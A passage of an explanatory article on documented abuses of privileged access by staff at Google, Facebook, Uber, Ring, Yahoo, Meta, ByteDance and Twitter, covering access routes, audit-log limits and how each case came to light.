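# Documented abuses of privileged access by cloud and technology provider staff

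## What access provider staff hold, and what counts as abuse of it

Providers are companies that run computing systems or online services on which others keep data or software. They include webmail services, social networks and cloud companies that rent out servers and storage. To keep those systems working, a provider gives some of its employees and contractors privileged access, the power to read, change or delete systems or data beyond what an ordinary user can. Since 2010, courts, companies and journalists have documented cases in which people used this access for their own ends. Some wanted to know what an acquaintance was writing, while others wanted money or revenge, or worked for a foreign government.

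The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, defines a *privileged user* as someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions closed to ordinary users. Google Cloud defines privileged access more narrowly, as staff access to customer data for the purpose of providing a service the customer has contracted for. An engineer who snoops would fall outside that definition. The broader sense, which covers the access staff hold however they use it, suits the cases better, because in most of them staff did have the access and used it for the wrong purpose.

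Whether access counts as abuse therefore depends on its purpose. NIST's *breach* entry covers break-ins by outsiders, but it also covers an authorised user who opens personal data "for an other than authorized purpose". Staff can commit a breach without bypassing any security control if they open a record for an unauthorised purpose, even if they could legitimately open the same record to make a repair.

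Security engineers try to reduce the problem with the rule of least privilege, which gives each person only the access their current task needs. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues motivate the rule by asking engineers to imagine wanting to harm their own organisation, and to consider what they could do and whether anyone would detect it. The rule is hard to follow because nobody knows in advance which customer's data a fault will involve, so on-call staff tend to hold either more access than their current task needs or a quick way of getting more.

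### How staff reach customers' data

The most familiar route is the customer-support tool, an internal program that lets a support worker view a customer's account, reset a password, change a contact address or look into a complaint. According to Google Cloud, its staff request access to customer data most often to resolve support tickets. Microsoft says its staff rarely need such access. Microsoft's *Approve audit support access requests to VMs using Customer Lockbox for Azure*, which announces a feature that lets customers approve these requests, gives the example of a fault in remote access that a support engineer can debug only with elevated permissions. Both accounts can be true, since a small fraction of a very large number of tickets is still a lot of lookups.

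Engineers have a more direct route because they can enter the production system, the live system that serves real users. Some bugs appear only with one customer's data, and an engineer who cannot look at that data may never find them. Site reliability engineers, who keep a live service running, often hold wide access for this reason. O'Reilly's *Investigating Systems*, a chapter of a handbook on secure systems, warns that even read-only debugging access carries a risk of abuse. Google Cloud says its own highly privileged employees who temporarily acquire elevated permissions "pose a higher insider risk".

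The control panel of a cloud account is a different kind of access route, because the people who use it usually work for the cloud company's customer. Many online services rent all their machines from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and their engineers create, copy and erase servers, databases and backups from a web page. Such a service is itself a provider to its own users, and one of its engineers can erase all of it from a laptop without using the cloud company's internal systems.

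An access key is a long string that lets a person or program act on a cloud account without a login screen. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the key consists of an identifier and a secret, and the holder uses both to sign each request. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* describes the keys as long-term credentials and advises customers to use temporary ones where they can. It also warns that a customer who gives a key to someone else may be giving that person "permanent access". A key copied into a private file works as well as the original, and it keeps working after its holder has left unless someone deletes the key.

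Finally, some staff have physical access because they replace failed disks and cable the racks. This gets less attention than the other routes, partly because a thief can do little with an encrypted disk without the keys. But someone at the machine can still unplug it, damage it or attach something to it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), therefore counts vendors and repair workers with a badge as insiders.

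Provider staff also open customer data for reasons other than support and repair. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, the manual for a log that shows customers when Google staff accessed their content, lists five categories of reasons: support requests, outages, Google's own technical maintenance, responses to legal process, and reviews for security, fraud or abuse. In the last two, unlike with a support request, the customer has not asked for help and may not know that anyone is looking.

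Such systems now also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. The developer, its cloud provider and a data-centre operator may each store or run the weights, and staff at any of them may have privileged access to the machines that do so.

### Current staff, former staff and people who only know the system

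In the simplest case, the abuser is a current employee or contractor of the provider. They use a valid account, often from their usual desk during their usual hours, and the system responds as designed.

Other people have left the organisation but still have working credentials. Offboarding, the set of steps that end a departing worker's access, is supposed to prevent this. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* from Carnegie Mellon University (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) provides a checklist that covers email, remote login and cloud accounts, as well as badges, keys and the access lists of server rooms. If the person held privileged access, the organisation must also change every shared password and the passwords of service accounts (accounts that programs use) and network devices, since any left unchanged would still let the person in. Gardner and colleagues' collection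 of incidents contains many such failures. In one, an organisation dismissed its director of information technology but left his administrator account open. About a month later he used it to delete some 1,000 files from the organisation's web server, which an outside company hosted in another state.

Staff departures are a dangerous time. Gardner and colleagues recorded termination as a source of stress in 375 incidents and resignation in 245, far more than any other source they listed. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported in September 2026 that CISA's revised guide has new material on hostile departures and on how remote work changes an employer's control over access.

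Former staff whose accounts are closed and badges returned still know how the provider's systems fit together, and perhaps which mistakes customers tend to make when setting them up. Definitions differ on whether an attack by such a person counts as insider abuse. CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to "or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, which includes every former engineer for life. The Department of Homeland Security's *Combating the Insider Threat* (2014) requires that the person "intentionally misused that access", and Gardner and colleagues likewise describe people who use their access to do harm. Under either of these narrower definitions, a former engineer who uses only that knowledge to exploit a customer's setup mistake is an outsider.

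The 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, which a former Amazon engineer carried out, counts as an insider case under the broad definition but probably not under the narrow ones. The narrow reading seems better for abuse of privileged access, since a person without access has none to abuse, and no offboarding procedure can take back what someone has learned. Still, some cases involve both knowledge from a former job and access that was never revoked. In another incident that Gardner and colleagues describe, a systems administrator at a messaging service reported a security flaw, saw his managers do nothing about it, and resigned. Six months later he used an email account that the company had never disabled to tell 5,600 of its customers about the flaw.

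### What people do with the access

Reading private data is the least visible form of abuse. When an employee opens the messages of a stranger or a former partner, the data stay where they were, nothing stops working, and the victim has no reason to suspect anything.

Copying data for someone else goes further, because the data end up with a competitor, criminal or government that wants to use them. Security specialists call copying data out of the system where they belong "exfiltration", and the means are often simple. Email leads the list that Gardner and colleagues compiled, with 141 incidents, followed by removable media such as memory sticks, with 90. Paper accounts for 80 and word of mouth for 42. A support worker who reads a phone number off the screen and repeats it to a friend has exfiltrated it, and no network monitor will record the transfer.

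When an insider deletes data, or threatens to delete or publish it, the victim usually finds out within hours because a service has gone down or a demand has arrived. A privileged insider has an advantage over most outside attackers in these cases, since the same person may control both the live data and the backups.

Staff who sell access may never look at the data themselves. They give a buyer a password, approve the buyer's login, or run lookups on request. CISA treats insiders who work with outside criminals as a separate category and notes that the criminals often do the recruiting. Unlike someone who buys copied records, a buyer of access can keep getting data until someone closes the account.

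These kinds of abuse overlap. An extortionist generally copies data before making threats, and someone who reads it out of curiosity may start copying it once somebody offers to pay. The kinds also leave very different traces, and reading leaves the faintest.

### One ticket, two lookups

An invented example shows why. A florist keeps her shop's files with a cloud provider. On a Tuesday she reports that last month's invoices will not open, and the provider assigns case 5120 to an engineer. He lists her files, reads one of the broken invoices and starts on a repair. On Wednesday, with the case still open, he goes back and reads her letters to a divorce lawyer, because he is a friend of her husband. With fields on the model of the log entries that Google Cloud shows its customers, the two visits look like this:

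| Log field | Tuesday, the repair | Wednesday, the snooping |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14 | 16:40 |
| Job family | Engineering | Engineering |
| Country of access | United States | United States |
| Type of reason | Customer-initiated support | Customer-initiated support |
| Detail of reason | Case 5120 | Case 5120 |
| Method | Internal read | Internal read |
| Permission | Data read | Data read |
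| File | invoices/march-07 | letters/april-02 |

Only the time and the file name differ between the two days, and the file name proves little, because an engineer fixing a storage fault has good reason to check whether neighbouring files are damaged too. The case number is genuine on both days. Google Cloud says that its staff cannot use a closed case, or one they are not linked to, to justify opening customer data, but this engineer would pass both checks.

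Google Cloud explains that a "data read" entry in its log of staff access means the person had permission to read customer data, and does not confirm that they read any. The entries also do not include the person's name. Microsoft's equivalent record gives the user only as "Microsoft Operator", according to the Australian Signals Directorate, which publishes guidance on secure use of Microsoft's cloud. A customer who wants to know who the person was would have to ask the provider.

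Hospitals had the same problem earlier. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) describes an electronic records system whose log stored the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action, but not the reason. Many more staff could open a given record than had a clinical or operational reason to. The paper proposes showing patients a short explanation beside each access. This would expose a nurse with no connection to the patient, but it would miss the engineer who had a valid reason to open the florist's data on Tuesday and none on Wednesday, because Tuesday's reason would appear to explain both accesses.

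### What the cases rest on

Knowledge of real cases comes mainly from court records, company statements and press reports. Court records are the most reliable, but what they establish depends on the stage of the case. An indictment or criminal complaint contains allegations. A guilty plea or guilty verdict establishes that the defendant committed the offence, though not every detail of the prosecutors' account. Gardner and colleagues included an incident in their collection of more than 3,000 only if a court had convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. This rule excludes cases that never reach court, such as those in which an employer quietly dismisses someone.

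A company knows more than anyone else about what its logs contain, but it has commercial and legal reasons to say little. Its technical manuals are good evidence of how a system should work and what the company promises, but weaker evidence of what happens in practice. Reporters can reach people whom the company would not put forward. These people often speak anonymously, so readers cannot judge how much they knew.

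Google confirmed that it had fired an engineer in 2010 for breaking its privacy policies, but the account of whose data he had opened came from the website Gawker. Silicon UK, a technology news site, reported Google's statement that it carefully controlled how many employees had access and that "a limited number of people will always need to access these systems". It also carried a remark Gawker had obtained from an unnamed former Google engineer, who said that site reliability engineers had "unfettered access" to the accounts on the services they oversaw. Both statements can be true, because a company can limit how many people have access and still let each of them see everything.

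## The Google engineer who read teenagers' accounts, 2010

In July 2010, Google dismissed David Barksdale, a 27-year-old site reliability engineer at its office in Kirkland, Washington, near Seattle. It made no announcement. The public learned of the dismissal on 14 September, when the gossip site Gawker published a report by Adrian Chen. Google issued a short statement the same day.

### What Gawker reported

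According to Chen in *Gawker* (2010), Barksdale met the teenagers through a technology group in the Seattle area and spied on at least four of them, boys and girls, for months. In the spring of 2010, a 15-year-old boy he had befriended refused to tell him the name of a new girlfriend. Barksdale opened the boy's call logs in Google Voice, Google's internet phone service, and found the girl's name and number. He then taunted the boy and threatened to call her.

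Barksdale also looked at contact lists and chat transcripts. A member of the discussion site MetaFilter, swift (2010), copied out a passage in which Chen wrote that Barksdale once quoted from a chat message he had looked up without the person's knowledge. When another teenager blocked him on Google's chat service, Barksdale changed the setting in the teenager's account to unblock himself.

Chen's source did not think Barksdale's motive was sexual, but said he had shown "extraordinarily questionable judgment", a phrase that the news agency AFP repeated in *Google fires engineer for violating privacy policies* (2010). Barksdale seems mainly to have wanted to impress people. The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails* reported that he boasted that he could access most of Google users' personal communications, and that parents and children eventually complained to the company.

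No report gives the date of the first intrusion or the first complaint, so the time to discovery, from the first abusive act to Google learning of it, is known only as "months". The only dated incident took place in the spring, and Google dismissed the engineer in July.

Chen cited "a source close to the incidents" for his account of them. Above the Law's *Check You Gmail* (2010) noted that Gawker offered little sourcing and assumed that the teenagers had told the story. Barksdale never gave his side in public. He confirmed to Gawker that Google had fired him but would not discuss why, and emailed that the site must have heard "some pretty wild things" if it thought his firing was news.

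Some details changed as other outlets repeated the story. Fox News, citing Gawker, wrote that Barksdale had met the teenagers online. A 2017 retelling, excerpted in Slashdot's *Tech Companies Have a History of Giving Low-Level Employees High-Level Access*, said he had listened to the boy's messages. That is a more serious intrusion than the access to call logs that Chen reported, because messages reveal what people said as well as whom they contacted. Chen's account is the better guide, since the later writers were working from it.

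### What Google confirmed

*Google Confirms That It Fired Engineer For Breaking Internal Privacy Policies* (Kincaid, 2010) printed in full a three-sentence statement signed by Bill Coughran, Google's senior vice president of engineering. Coughran said that Google had dismissed Barksdale for breaking its "strict internal privacy policies", then described how Google controlled staff access and why some staff would always need it. He did not mention teenagers, phone logs or complaints from parents.

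Kincaid pointed out that Google had not denied anything in Gawker's account. This is some evidence for the account, since a company would have good reason to deny a false story about children. But Brewster reported in *Google fires engineer for breaking privacy policy* that Google declined to comment on whether the allegations were true, and it also refused to confirm details to the Los Angeles Times. Fox News wrote that a Google official had "confirmed the report", which overstates what Coughran said.

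Google's press staff said a little more than he did. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Barksdale "allegedly accessed information of several users who were minors", according to MediaPost's *Google Fires Engineer Over Privacy Breach*. A spokesperson also told TechCrunch, the technology site Kincaid wrote for, about an earlier dismissal and said it had not involved minors, a remark that makes sense only if Barksdale's case did.

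The parents' complaints also have some indirect support. A Google employee who was not authorised to discuss the matter told the Los Angeles Times about a request from one of the families (*Google fires employee for snooping on users*), so Google had evidently been in touch with them. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Barksdale opened the accounts of several minors and lost his job for it. The details about the call log, the threat to phone the girl and the removed block come only from Gawker's source.

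### Why nobody at Google noticed first

Google did not explain in 2010 why it had to hear about Barksdale from outside the company. The fullest explanation came from former staff who spoke to Gawker.

*Google Fired Engineer for Privacy Violations* (Prince, 2010) reports that the "unfettered access" one source described covered only the services an engineer oversaw. Yet Barksdale reportedly got into Google Voice, Gmail and Google's chat service. Nobody has said whether his duties covered all three or the limit was loose in practice.

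Chen suggested that the intrusions "may have escaped notice" because they looked like ordinary work (the blog post *Gawker Reports on Ex-Google Engineer Reportedly Showing his Unfettered Power to Teens* reproduces the passage). Site reliability engineers logged in to Google's servers remotely many times a day, often at odd hours, and a former employee told Chen that he had looked at stored information "every hour I was awake". The former employee also said that Google did not closely monitor these engineers for improper access because it regarded them as experienced and trustworthy.

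Chen tentatively inferred the first of these reasons, and the second comes from one unnamed person who had already left the company. Both are plausible. An automatic check for strange hours or remote logins would have been useless against engineers who routinely worked that way. A handful of teenagers' accounts, opened now and then over some months, would have been a tiny part of what such an engineer accessed.

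A reviewer could perhaps have spotted that Barksdale kept returning to the same few accounts with no fault to fix, but only if the logs recorded a reason for each visit or someone compared the visits with his assigned work. It is not publicly known whether Google's logs allowed this in 2010.

Barksdale gave himself away. He taunted the boy who had a girlfriend with what he found in the boy's account, and the teenager who had blocked him could see that the block was gone. Route Fifty's *Google fires engineer for stalking* (2010) speculates that the unblocking led to his downfall. If he had read the accounts and kept quiet, as the engineer in the florist example did, the families would not have known to complain. His case is therefore poor evidence of whether, or how quickly, Google would have caught a discreet snooper.

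Route Fifty's columnist also wrote that, once the parents had complained, Google easily found out from its log files what Barksdale had been doing. Google never described its investigation, so this may only be a reasonable assumption. If it is right, the logs had held the evidence for months and nobody had looked at it. Techdirt's *Google Engineer Fired For Spying On Teen Users; Serious Privacy Concerns Raised* (2010) objected on the same grounds, that Google had learned of the spying from parents and that its statement did not explain how it monitored the people it gave access to.

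Google had other safeguards at the time, but they were built for other threats. The Independent described a June 2010 white paper in which Google said it stored data in fragments across different servers so that outside hackers could not piece it together. This protects data from someone who steals a disk, but Google's own software has to reassemble the fragments before an engineer can repair anything. The Los Angeles Times, also citing a company white paper, noted that Google ran criminal background checks on people it hired. Those checks could only reveal what a person had done before joining.

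### The earlier dismissal and Google's promise

The earlier dismissal became public only because reporters were asking about Barksdale. TechCrunch reported it first, and a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had dismissed another employee over a similar breach of privacy, according to InformationWeek's *Google Fires Engineer For Spying On Users*. Google did not disclose the employee's name, the date, the service involved, the number of users spied on or how it had discovered the breach.

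Google had thus dismissed at least two employees for misusing user data by September 2010, and it dismissed more in later years. That count excludes any staff whom Google had not caught. Google had announced neither of the two cases. The privacy blogger who posted an extract from Chen's report thought this was a serious mistake, and argued that Google should have disclosed the Barksdale case itself and explained what it was doing to prevent another.

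Google promised only one specific change, which Coughran described as "significantly increasing the amount of time we spend auditing our logs". He gave no figures and did not say whether reviewers would check every engineer or only a sample. A Google spokesman later refused to tell The Independent how many of the company's 20,000 employees could open customers' accounts.

Gawker's *Four Questions Google Still Needs to Answer About Its Creepy Engineer* criticised the promise as more of what had already failed. That is a little unfair, because checking more logs could well have helped if Google had been checking few of them, or none for site reliability engineers. But what reviewers look for matters more than how long they spend, and extra hours would achieve little if improper access looked the same in the log as proper access. Log review also works after the fact, so even a perfect reviewer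 would have caught Barksdale only after he had opened the boy's call log.

Gawker's publisher, Nick Denton, proposed a "double key", under which a second employee would have to authorise any access to private data. Security engineers call this multi-party approval. Under such a rule, Barksdale would have had to give a colleague a reason before opening a teenager's account. The drawback is delay, which is serious for engineers restoring a broken service at night.

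People who need access to users' data, as Coughran said a limited number always would, do not necessarily need to use it alone. The privacy advocate Lauren Weinstein raised this point on the day the story broke, asking in PRIVACY Forum's *In Perspective* (2010) whether one person at Google could open users' data without authorisation for the specific case and without another employee's oversight. Weinstein accepted that possible litigation might keep Google quiet about Barksdale himself, but saw no such excuse for silence about its general rules. Google later restricted its engineers' access to live systems in ways that resemble Denton's suggestion.

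### No charges by September 2010

Route Fifty reported in September 2010 that no criminal charges had been filed. Nothing in the reports suggests that prosecutors had opened an investigation by then, and it is not established whether they took up the case later.

Commentators thought there were grounds for prosecution. Gawker, citing a Forbes writer, named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and the Stored Communications Act, which protects messages held by service providers. Newser's *Snooping Google Engineer Could Face Jail Time* mentioned a possible five years in prison under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the Stored Communications Act, but added that first offenders usually got a fine. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had seen the government use both the Electronic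 Communications Privacy Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who got into someone else's mailbox. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning applies to an employee with a valid login, which is one reason prosecutions for snooping are rare.

Michael Arrington, the founder of TechCrunch, wanted Google to press charges over the conduct behind both dismissals. Google could only decide whether to go to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges in the United States. The employee who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the company had not pressed charges because one of the families had asked it not to and wished to remain anonymous.

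Gawker was not persuaded, pointing out that there were at least three other victims and that Google could have reported the crime without exposing that family. But it gave no evidence for its assumption that the other families were willing to go to the police. The request may still have been a good reason for Google not to report the crime. A criminal case could have drawn the children into court, and a family whose son's private records had just been read by a stranger might well have wanted the matter to end.

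Google had its own reasons to want to keep quiet, whatever the family wanted. Gawker quoted the security researcher Christopher Soghoian, who noted that Google had called in the National Security Agency when Chinese hackers broke into its servers but did not tell the government when its own employees looked at users' data.

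## Staff who looked up users' private data after 2010

Since 2010, staff have looked up users' private data for improper purposes at Facebook, Uber, Yahoo, the camera maker Ring and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Google has dismissed more employees besides Barksdale. The evidence varies in quality. A Yahoo engineer pleaded guilty, but much of what is known about Uber and Ring comes from allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which both companies settled without a trial. The Facebook figures come from a book by two reporters.

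### Dismissals at Google and Facebook

Google dismissed 18 people over security matters in 2018, 26 in 2019 and 36 in 2020, according to Vice's *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse*. The 2020 figure comes from an internal Google document, and the other two from the unnamed person who leaked it.

Most of these 80 people had probably not spied on users. Of the allegations against staff in 2020, 86% included mishandling confidential information, for example by sending internal material to outsiders. Only 10% concerned misuse of systems, down from 13% in 2019, and that category covers opening, altering or deleting data about Google's employees as well as its users. If dismissals followed the same proportions, about three people in 2019 and four in 2020 lost their jobs over such misuse. This is a rough guess, because Google also gives warnings and training, and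 it may dismiss people more readily for some offences than others. Google told Vice that most cases involved corporate information and that violations were "consistently low", but gave no separate figure for user data.

*An Ugly Truth* (2021), by the New York Times reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, says that Facebook dismissed 52 employees between January 2014 and August 2015 for exploiting their access to user data. It adds that the vast majority of the engineers involved were men looking up women they were interested in. Pixel Envy quotes the passage in *In a Period of Eighteen Months, Over Fifty Facebook Engineers Were Fired*. The period is 20 months, not the 18 in that title, so Facebook dismissed an average of two to three people a month.

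A Facebook engineer opened the profile of a woman he had once dated. He could see her politics, her lifestyle and her real-time location. MIT Technology Review's *Why Facebook can never fix itself* (2021) notes that everyone who worked at Facebook then had this access, whatever their job or seniority.

More than 16,000 employees could access users' private data in September 2015, when Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, said that engineers had abused this access "nearly every month" (the book, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Stalkers*, 2021). The 52 employees whom Facebook caught and dismissed over 20 months equal about one in 300 of those with access. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, was reportedly upset when he learned how widespread the abuse was (Fox Business, *Facebook reportedly fired 52 employees who were caught spying on users*). But one employee told Frenkel and Kang that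 limiting how much data the company retained would have been "antithetical to Mark's DNA". Facebook responded to the book by saying it had fired every employee it found improperly accessing data, which may well be true but does not show how many it failed to find.

In May 2018, Facebook was investigating a claim that an engineer had used its data to stalk women online, according to *Facebook Engineer Accused of Stalking Women Online Using Company Data* (Donnelly, 2018). Facebook said that it had "strict technical controls" and that employees could reach only the data they needed for their jobs. If that was true, it had ended the general access of 2015, but an engineer whose job required a lot of user data would still have had access to a lot of it.

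### Uber's God View and the promise to monitor

Uber's staff had an internal tool, God View, that showed an aerial picture of all the passengers and drivers in an area. Josh Mohrer, the company's New York manager, looked up reporters' use of the service without their permission, including through God View, according to Fortune (2016). His motive is less clear than that of the men at Facebook. BuzzFeed revealed the lookups, and Uber investigated and eventually disciplined him.

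New York's attorney general opened an inquiry, which Uber settled in January 2016 for $20,000. The settlement also covered a separate investigation into a breach of drivers' data, according to CBS New York's *Uber Agrees To Enhance User Information Protections In Agreement With N.Y. AG*. The change to the tool mattered more than the payment. Dispatchers do not need passengers' names to see whether a district has enough cars, and International Business Times reported that Uber removed riders' identities from the aerial view and limited employees' access to rider information.

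In November 2014, as the news reports spread, Uber also promised close, ongoing monitoring of staff access. The FTC (2017) later charged it with deceiving customers, in part because it had not kept that promise. Uber built an automated monitoring system in December 2014, but the FTC alleged that the system was not designed or staffed to handle thousands of employees and temporary workers. Uber stopped using it around August 2015 and began work on a replacement.

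From then until May 2016, Uber was slow to follow up automated alerts about possible misuse. For about the first six months, the FTC said, it monitored access only to the accounts of a set of "internal high-profile users", such as its own executives. In those months, Uber would have learned that an employee had looked up an ordinary rider only if a colleague reported it.

Uber agreed to a privacy program and to independent audits every two years for 20 years. These obligations were much heavier than those New York had imposed, and they resulted from Uber's public statements about monitoring. Uber's experience suggests that a promise to watch staff more closely, such as Google's in 2010, can lapse within a year if nobody outside the company checks.

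### Ring and the 81 women

Ring, which Amazon bought in February 2018, sells doorbells and cameras that record video in and around people's homes. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), Ring gave every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to every customer's videos until September 2017, and let them download the videos without restriction until July 2017. An engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera, who might have needed some outdoor footage, could also watch customers in their bedrooms.

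Between June and August 2017, a male Ring employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 female customers and colleagues. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Master Bathroom", and often watched for an hour or more a day. A female colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor passed the report on only after seeing that the man watched only "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and dismissed him.

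Ring cut back access in stages, and further incidents followed:

- In September 2017, it stopped customer-service agents from viewing videos without the customer's consent. Hundreds of other staff and contractors kept full access, and in January 2018 a male employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings.
- In February 2018, it limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see. The same month, a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised connection to Ring's services to try to reach customers' videos, and in May an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings.
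- In February 2019, it required the customer's consent before most staff could view private videos. But a whistleblower reported in August 2020 that an employee had given Ring devices to numerous people and secretly watched their videos from March 2018 until he left in September 2019, taking copies with him.

The last case suggests a gap in consent rules. The FTC did not explain how the employee gained access, but if he set up the devices he gave away, he may have controlled the accounts, and a request for consent would then have gone to him.

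Ring paid $5.8 million for customer refunds and agreed to delete videos it obtained before 2018 and any work products derived from them, the FTC announced. A federal court entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* in June 2023. Amazon disputed the allegations and said Ring had fixed the problems years earlier, according to CBS News' *Amazon's Ring gave employees "unfettered" access to customer videos, FTC alleges*. That timing is partly consistent with the FTC's account, in which the main restrictions were in place by February 2019.

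### Engineers who worked around the controls at Yahoo and Meta

Reyes Daniel Ruiz, who worked at Yahoo for more than ten years, went beyond the access his employer had given him, unlike the men at Facebook and Ring. He was a reliability engineer on products that included Yahoo Mail, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former Yahoo engineer pleads guilty to hacking 6,000+ user accounts* (2019). In September 2019 he admitted to cracking users' passwords and using internal systems to break into about 6,000 accounts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Yahoo Software Engineer Pleads Guilty To Using Work Access*. He targeted younger women, including friends and colleagues, and copied sexual images and videos to a drive at home.

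Ruiz also used the Yahoo mailboxes to get into victims' iCloud, Facebook, Gmail and Dropbox accounts. He could request a password reset from one of these services and collect the emailed link from the victim's Yahoo inbox, so strong passwords on those accounts would not have stopped him.

After Yahoo noticed the suspicious account activity, Ruiz destroyed the computer and hard drive that held the images. He pleaded guilty to one count of computer intrusion.

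The newest case became public in April 2026. London's Metropolitan Police allege that a former engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company, downloaded about 30,000 of Facebook users' private images. Police say he wrote a script "designed to circumvent Meta's internal detection systems", according to court papers quoted in Rigley's *Facebook engineer faces criminal probe for 'downloading 30,000 private pictures'*. Neither the police nor Meta has explained how the script worked.

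Police allege that a former Meta engineer downloaded about 30,000 private Facebook photos. Meta said it had discovered the access more than a year earlier, dismissed him immediately, notified the users and gone to the police. PetaPixel's *Ex-Facebook Employee Investigated for Downloading 30,000 Private Photos* (2026) reported that officers arrested him in November 2025 and that he was on bail in April 2026. Neither a motive nor the number of users affected is public. The Next Web's *Former Meta engineer probed over 30,000 private Facebook photos* (2026) says the pictures are now "in circulation outside the platform", which police have not alleged.

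In March 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Nairobi had described watching intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, according to PetaPixel. The contractors had been hired to label the video for training AI systems, so this was not an abuse of access, though people filmed undressing might find it almost as invasive.

### ByteDance's hunt for leaks

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns the video app TikTok, disclosed in December 2022 that some of its staff had improperly opened the TikTok data of two journalists. The staff were acting for the company, whose internal audit team wanted to find out who had been leaking internal material to the press. Fortune (2022) reported that the team looked at data from journalists' accounts, including IP addresses, which identify an internet connection.

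Emily Baker-White, one of the journalists, described the method in the interview *TikTok was scared and freaked out*. She had written about recordings of internal meetings which showed that people in China were still opening American users' private data. The investigators compared the IP addresses linked to her TikTok account with those linked to employees' accounts. A match could mean that a reporter and an employee had been in the same place and might have met, but it is weak evidence because strangers in the same café can share a connection. The search did not find the source, according to Reuters' *ByteDance finds employees obtained TikTok user data of two journalists* (2022).

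SiliconANGLE's *TikTok's parent company fired four employees for accessing data on Western journalists* (2022) reported that other users in the United States were also caught up in the search. Rappler, citing Forbes, named two of the people who left: Chris Lepitak, the chief internal auditor, whom ByteDance fired, and Song Ye, the executive he reported to, who resigned. Ye reported directly to the chief executive, but that does not establish that the chief executive knew about the search.

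TikTok's head, Shou Chew, told staff that the people involved had "misused their authority". The usual remedies would work badly here, even though his description makes the affair sound like a larger version of what happened at Facebook. Multi-party approval would have stopped few of these lookups, because the second person could have been a colleague on the same investigation. A log reviewer would have found a true reason beside each entry. Preventing this kind of abuse requires someone who can refuse a request from the company's own auditors.

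### How the cases compare

| Company and period | Access used | People affected | Motive | How it came to light | Employer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2014 | God View and rider records | Reporters, number unclear | Unclear | Press reports | Disciplined the manager; removed names from God View |
| Facebook, 2014–2015 | Internal systems open to all staff | Unknown | Mostly men's interest in women | Unclear | Dismissed 52 employees |
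| Ring, 2017 (FTC allegation) | Unrestricted access to videos | At least 81 women | Sexual | A colleague's report | Dismissed him; narrowed access in stages |
| Google, 2018–2020 | Various | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Dismissed 80 people, probably few over user data |
| Yahoo (guilty plea, 2019) | Internal systems and cracked passwords | About 6,000 accounts | Sexual | Yahoo noticed unusual activity | Unclear; he had left by the time of his plea |
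| ByteDance, 2022 | TikTok account data | Two journalists and some other users | Finding a leaker | Press allegations and an internal inquiry | Several staff dismissed or resigned |
| Meta, found by early 2025 (police allegation) | A script that copied private photos | About 30,000 images, users unknown | Unknown | Meta discovered it | Dismissed him; told users and police |

Except at ByteDance, one person could look up a user's data without a colleague's agreement. At Facebook and Ring, staff also did the same kind of lookup all day for good reasons, which is why Ring's supervisor at first saw nothing odd in an engineer opening so many accounts. By contrast, Ruiz's password cracking and the script that police describe at Meta both involved steps that no repair required and very large numbers of accounts or files, and in both cases the company itself noticed. A single lookup of one person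 leaves much less evidence for a monitoring system to detect.

Most of these people also had far more access than their jobs required. Uber, for instance, let its engineers share a single access key that opened all the data it kept with its cloud provider. Some engineers may need wide access to fix faults quickly, but that hardly justifies giving it to all staff. In September 2017, weeks after Ring learned of the man who had watched 81 women, its support agents began opening videos only with customers' consent. This suggests that they had never needed access to everyone's videos.

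The column for people affected is the least complete. The most reliable figures are for Yahoo, from a prosecutor, and for Ring, from the FTC. The FTC could count only the women in the one Ring case that a colleague had reported. Ring did not monitor staff access before February 2019, so it could not say how many other employees had done the same.

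## The Twitter employees who passed user data to Saudi Arabia, 2014–2015

In 2014 and 2015, two employees of Twitter (now X) looked up users for a Saudi official, whereas the staff described so far acted for themselves or, at ByteDance, for their employer. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's partnerships with media and public figures in the Middle East and North Africa. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was a site reliability engineer. Both worked in San Francisco.

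A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah left the country before prosecutors charged him. The allegations against him come mainly from a sworn statement by an FBI agent, Letitia Wu, in *Criminal Complaint* (2019). Yet the evidence that private data reached a Saudi official is stronger in Alzabarah's case than in Abouammo's.

### How each man was drawn in

Half of Twitter's users in Abouammo's region were in Saudi Arabia, and the company expected him to look after influential people there. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of Twitter's offices for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, the prince who later became the country's de facto ruler. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant "Allegedly Provided Confidential Information About Dissident Saudi Twitter Users"*, a law blog post that reproduces the appeals court's account of the facts,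 describes how Binasaker then asked for help getting the prince's account verified with a badge confirming that it was genuine. An employee of the prince's foundation later reported an account that was impersonating the prince. Handling such requests was part of Abouammo's job.

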